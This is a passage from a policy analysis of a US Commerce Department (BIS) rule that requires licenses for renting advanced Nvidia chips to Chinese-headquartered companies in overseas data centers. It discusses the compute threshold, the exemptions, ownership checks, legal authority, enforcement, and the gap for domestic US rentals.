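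Renting is therefore still the easiest lawful way for a Chinese company to use a large number of Nvidia's better chips, at least on paper. The usual justification for allowing it is that a host can cut off a tenant. BIS could also attach conditions to a rental license, such as regular reports on what the customer is doing. How much the rule restricts Chinese developers will depend on how many licenses BIS grants.

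### The threshold in chips

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit of 12,000,000 TPP is about 760 H100s. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the limit is about 330 B200s. The largest Capacity Block of H100s that an AWS customer can book has 512 chips, about two-thirds of the limit.

| Rental | Computing power in TPP | Compared with the threshold | Does the host need a license to continue? |
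|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University, if it used one server with eight H100s | About 127,000 | 1% | No |
| INF Tech in Indonesia, 2,300 Blackwell chips | 83 to 92 million | 7 to 8 times | Yes |
| Tencent in Japan, 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 times | Yes |
| ByteDance in Malaysia | Not public | Probably far above | Yes, except for recommender systems |
| ByteDance in the United States | Not public | Unknown | Apparently not |

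The range for INF Tech reflects the different speeds of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. To stay below the threshold, INF Tech could keep at most four of its 32 racks, because a fifth would put it over with either version of the chip.

The threshold is low compared with the computing needed to train a frontier model. At 40 percent of full speed, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second (760 × 989 trillion × 0.4). They would need about ten and a half years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the usual threshold in AI laws. Even 10²⁵ operations would take just over a year, and the resulting model would be well out of date by then.

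BIS's threshold measures the computing power a customer has at one time, while Egan and Heim's proposal counts operations over the whole rental. This makes BIS's threshold much harder to evade by switching providers. A developer that rented 20,000 H100s from ten providers in turn, to stay below an operations threshold at each, would exceed BIS's limit 26 times over on the first day. The host also doesn't need to estimate how efficiently the customer uses the chips, because TPP depends only on the hardware.

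A developer could still stay under the limit by training across many sites at once. About 27 unlinked data centers with 750 H100s each would supply 20,000 chips. The developer would have to connect them over ordinary long-distance networks, which would slow training considerably. Regulators could also argue that these connections make the sites "linked", even though the operator of each data center might not know about the others. Better methods for training across distant sites would make this question more important.

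The limit also works less well for finished models. Two servers with eight H200s each can hold a model with a trillion weights, and an H200 has the same TPP as an H100. A Chinese company could therefore rent 47 such pairs without a license and use them to answer questions from many people. BIS wants to prevent Chinese companies from training or running advanced models for military or intelligence purposes, but running a model for a small group of analysts takes far fewer than 760 chips. A threshold low enough to stop this would also cover thousands of ordinary business customers, so BIS is probably right to concentrate on large clusters.

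A fixed TPP threshold accounts for better hardware, because customers need fewer chips to reach it as chips improve. BIS would still have to lower it as training methods improve.

### The exception for recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts people see. BIS exempted these systems because, in its view, they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception also lets Southeast Asian data centers keep a lot of harmless business.

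The Chinese companies with the largest recommender systems also develop AI models. ByteDance needs computing power for TikTok's recommendations and for its language models, and Alibaba runs both online shops and an AI laboratory. The same GPUs can do either job. A host that rents 10,000 chips to ByteDance for recommendations would need a way to detect whether ByteDance began training a language model on them.

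A recommender system looks up small pieces of information about millions of users and products, while training a language model keeps the chips' arithmetic units busy for weeks. A provider could probably recognize a large language-model training run on a cluster that was supposed to be making recommendations, unless the customer rented bare-metal servers or used confidential computing. If the cluster ran both, the provider would find it much harder to tell them apart. The exception would be easier to enforce if its conditions kept recommender systems on separate machines.

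### Five countries that now need a license for every customer

The new rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

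Reported rentals may explain most of the list. Megaspeed is in Singapore, INF Tech's host is in Indonesia, ByteDance's large cluster is in Malaysia, and Moonshot AI's alleged supplier is in Thailand.

Companies headquartered in the United States and their foreign subsidiaries are exempt from this country requirement. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, they must file monthly reports in return. Oracle can therefore send chips to its own machines in Malaysia without a license for the destination, unless it knows the chips will serve ByteDance's language models above the threshold. Suppliers to Indosat, the Indonesian company that hosts INF Tech, now need a license even for chips that will serve only Indonesian customers.

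This exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, which could wait months for chips while Amazon or Microsoft installs them nearby. The advantage is partly justified because BIS can inspect an American company's records and fine it much more easily. But the governments of the five countries, especially those trying to build their own AI industries, could reasonably see it as protection for American business.

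Countries as well as companies could face penalties under the rule. BIS plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and it lists import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the export control system as possible consequences. A government that values its trade with the United States may decide to inspect the data centers in its country, which would help BIS more than any paperwork from the hosts.

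### What hosts and chip sellers have to find out

BIS requires data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls part of a customer, even through other companies. The rule covers foreign chip factories because it also makes it harder for designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad.

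The ownership check is broader than the license requirement. If a Chinese investor owns 30 percent of a Singapore company headquartered there, the host has to identify the investor but does not need a license on that basis alone, because the investor is not the company's ultimate parent. Knowing about the investor should still help the host recognize a customer that is acting for somebody in China.

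A company could exploit the difference. Three Chinese investors might each own a third of a business and control it together without any of them being its parent. A Chinese start-up could also move its headquarters to Singapore while keeping most of its engineers in Shanghai. BIS can respond by judging where a company's managers actually make decisions, but a host would struggle to establish this from registration papers. A test based on combined Chinese ownership would be simpler to apply, but it would also catch companies that just have a few passive Chinese investors.

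Hosts also need to check their customers' customers, because indirect access counts. A host reaches the threshold only with hundreds of advanced chips, which bring in enough money to justify this work, though a small rental might not. At $2 an hour each, 760 H100s cost about $13 million a year to rent, far more than a proper investigation would cost.

The duties BIS sets out for data centers focus on identifying who uses the chips. They do little to protect American developers from theft, unlike the security standards in the 2024 program and the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule also removes the Diffusion Rule's classification for AI model weights.

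### Can BIS regulate a rental?

A data center might object on legal grounds that BIS has given itself a power that Congress has not yet granted. BIS spent years describing cloud computing as outside its rules, and Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act because BIS's powers over rentals seemed inadequate.

BIS describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls". Its rules already cover what buyers do with certain goods after delivery, and a change of use or user within a foreign country can count as an "in-country transfer". American law also applies to many chips made abroad, such as Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, because their makers use American technology. On this view, BIS is regulating what a data center does with a controlled chip, and the 2009 opinion about computing services can remain valid. Wiley similarly writes that the rule significantly narrows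 the old position without fully overturning it.

The argument is strong for new shipments, where a chip crosses a border and the seller knows what it is for. It is weaker when a data center changes tenants, because the chip has not moved and the data center still owns it. The unpassed bill does not settle the question, since members of Congress sometimes propose laws to confirm or clarify a power that an agency already has. A court may never decide the question, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the usual procedures for challenging a regulation, and a data center that sued BIS would still need its approval for the next generation of chips.

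The dispute over past rentals is more serious for companies that thought they were following the law. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier data center projects "significant but contestable". Part of the disagreement may be about what "for" means. Since 2023, companies have needed a license for advanced chips that are "for" a Chinese-headquartered company. If a data center operator buys 2,300 chips because INF Tech has agreed to rent them, BIS could say the chips were for INF Tech from the start. The operator could reply that it bought the chips for itself and sold only a service, which the 2009 opinion allowed.

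The data centers have the better case on fairness. Wiley states that before November, export controls did not bar them from providing remote access to places where BIS would have required a license for the chips themselves. BIS also told operators in May that they did not have to stop ongoing use. It would be harsh to punish a company for relying on this, unless it hid the real customer or helped move chips into China.

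### How BIS could enforce the rule

Rules on shipments are already hard to enforce, and BIS now also has to know who is using chips at any given time in data centers it does not control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, written before the rule, described restrictions on remote access as a shift from blocking individual shipments to managing how computing power is accumulated and used over time. It expected this approach to depend much more on companies' compliance work and to involve trade-offs between security and commercial competitiveness.

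The rule's reach depends heavily on its definition of knowledge, which, as in Commerce's 2024 draft, includes being aware that something is highly probable. Nvidia would therefore have to ask questions if a former marketing software company ordered 15,000 B200s, the number Datasection needed for its business with Tencent. But if the buyer had a plausible list of Japanese customers and changed its plans a year later, Nvidia would probably not be responsible. The data center's operator would be responsible, but the data center might be in a country where BIS has no authority to search it.

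BIS can impose a powerful penalty in such cases by stopping a foreign data center from getting new American chips. It did this to Megaspeed four days after the rule took effect by adding the company to the Entity List. The penalty should worry a host that wants to stay in business for years, since its chips will soon be out of date. It is much less of a threat to a company set up to serve one customer, because the owners can let it fail and start another.

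Hosts could record how many chips each tenant uses, without reading anyone's data, and keep the records for inspection. An inspector could then compare the records with the site's electricity bills and chip count. For very large clusters, this would be a fairly good check on how much computing power was rented, but it would not prove who was using it.

The rule's unusual origin adds some uncertainty. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the work on it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The rule is just as binding, but BIS officials still have to answer companies' questions and decide on licenses, and they may have to interpret wording they did not choose. Treasury's involvement may help, because its sanctions work has given it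 long experience of tracing who owns foreign companies.

### Rentals inside the United States

BIS describes the location of the data centers inconsistently, as "overseas" in its summary and "wherever located" in its explanation of the license requirement. The second phrase might seem to include Oracle's data centers in the United States, where ByteDance has rented Nvidia chips.

The rule probably does not cover data centers in the United States, because its license requirement applies to an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. A chip that Oracle installs and keeps in Texas involves none of these. Bringing the chip in from a factory in Taiwan would not count as a reexport, which BIS defines as a shipment between two foreign countries. Oracle could therefore rent 20,000 chips in Texas to ByteDance without a license under this rule, while a Japanese company would need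 one to rent out 800.

Chips at American sites might still count when those sites are linked to foreign ones. If a provider rents a Chinese company a single system made up of 500 H100s in Malaysia and 5,000 in Texas, BIS could count all 5,500 when the provider wants to send more chips to Malaysia. Keeping the two sites separate would avoid the combined count.

The exception for domestic rentals is hard to justify if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips, as BIS states. A customer that trains a model in the United States and downloads the weights can do the same things with it as if it had trained the model abroad. There is still a case for the exception, because American investigators can use warrants and subpoenas to get records from a data center in Texas, and the provider can't move the chips to China without exporting them. The new rule might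 also lead some Chinese developers to switch from Southeast Asia to the United States, where they would be easier to watch. Closing the exception would probably take something like the House version of the Remote Access Security Act.

BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method for adding up linked sites to be among the main subjects. Existing hosts need their licenses only 29 days after comments close, so they can't delay until they know whether BIS will change either of them.
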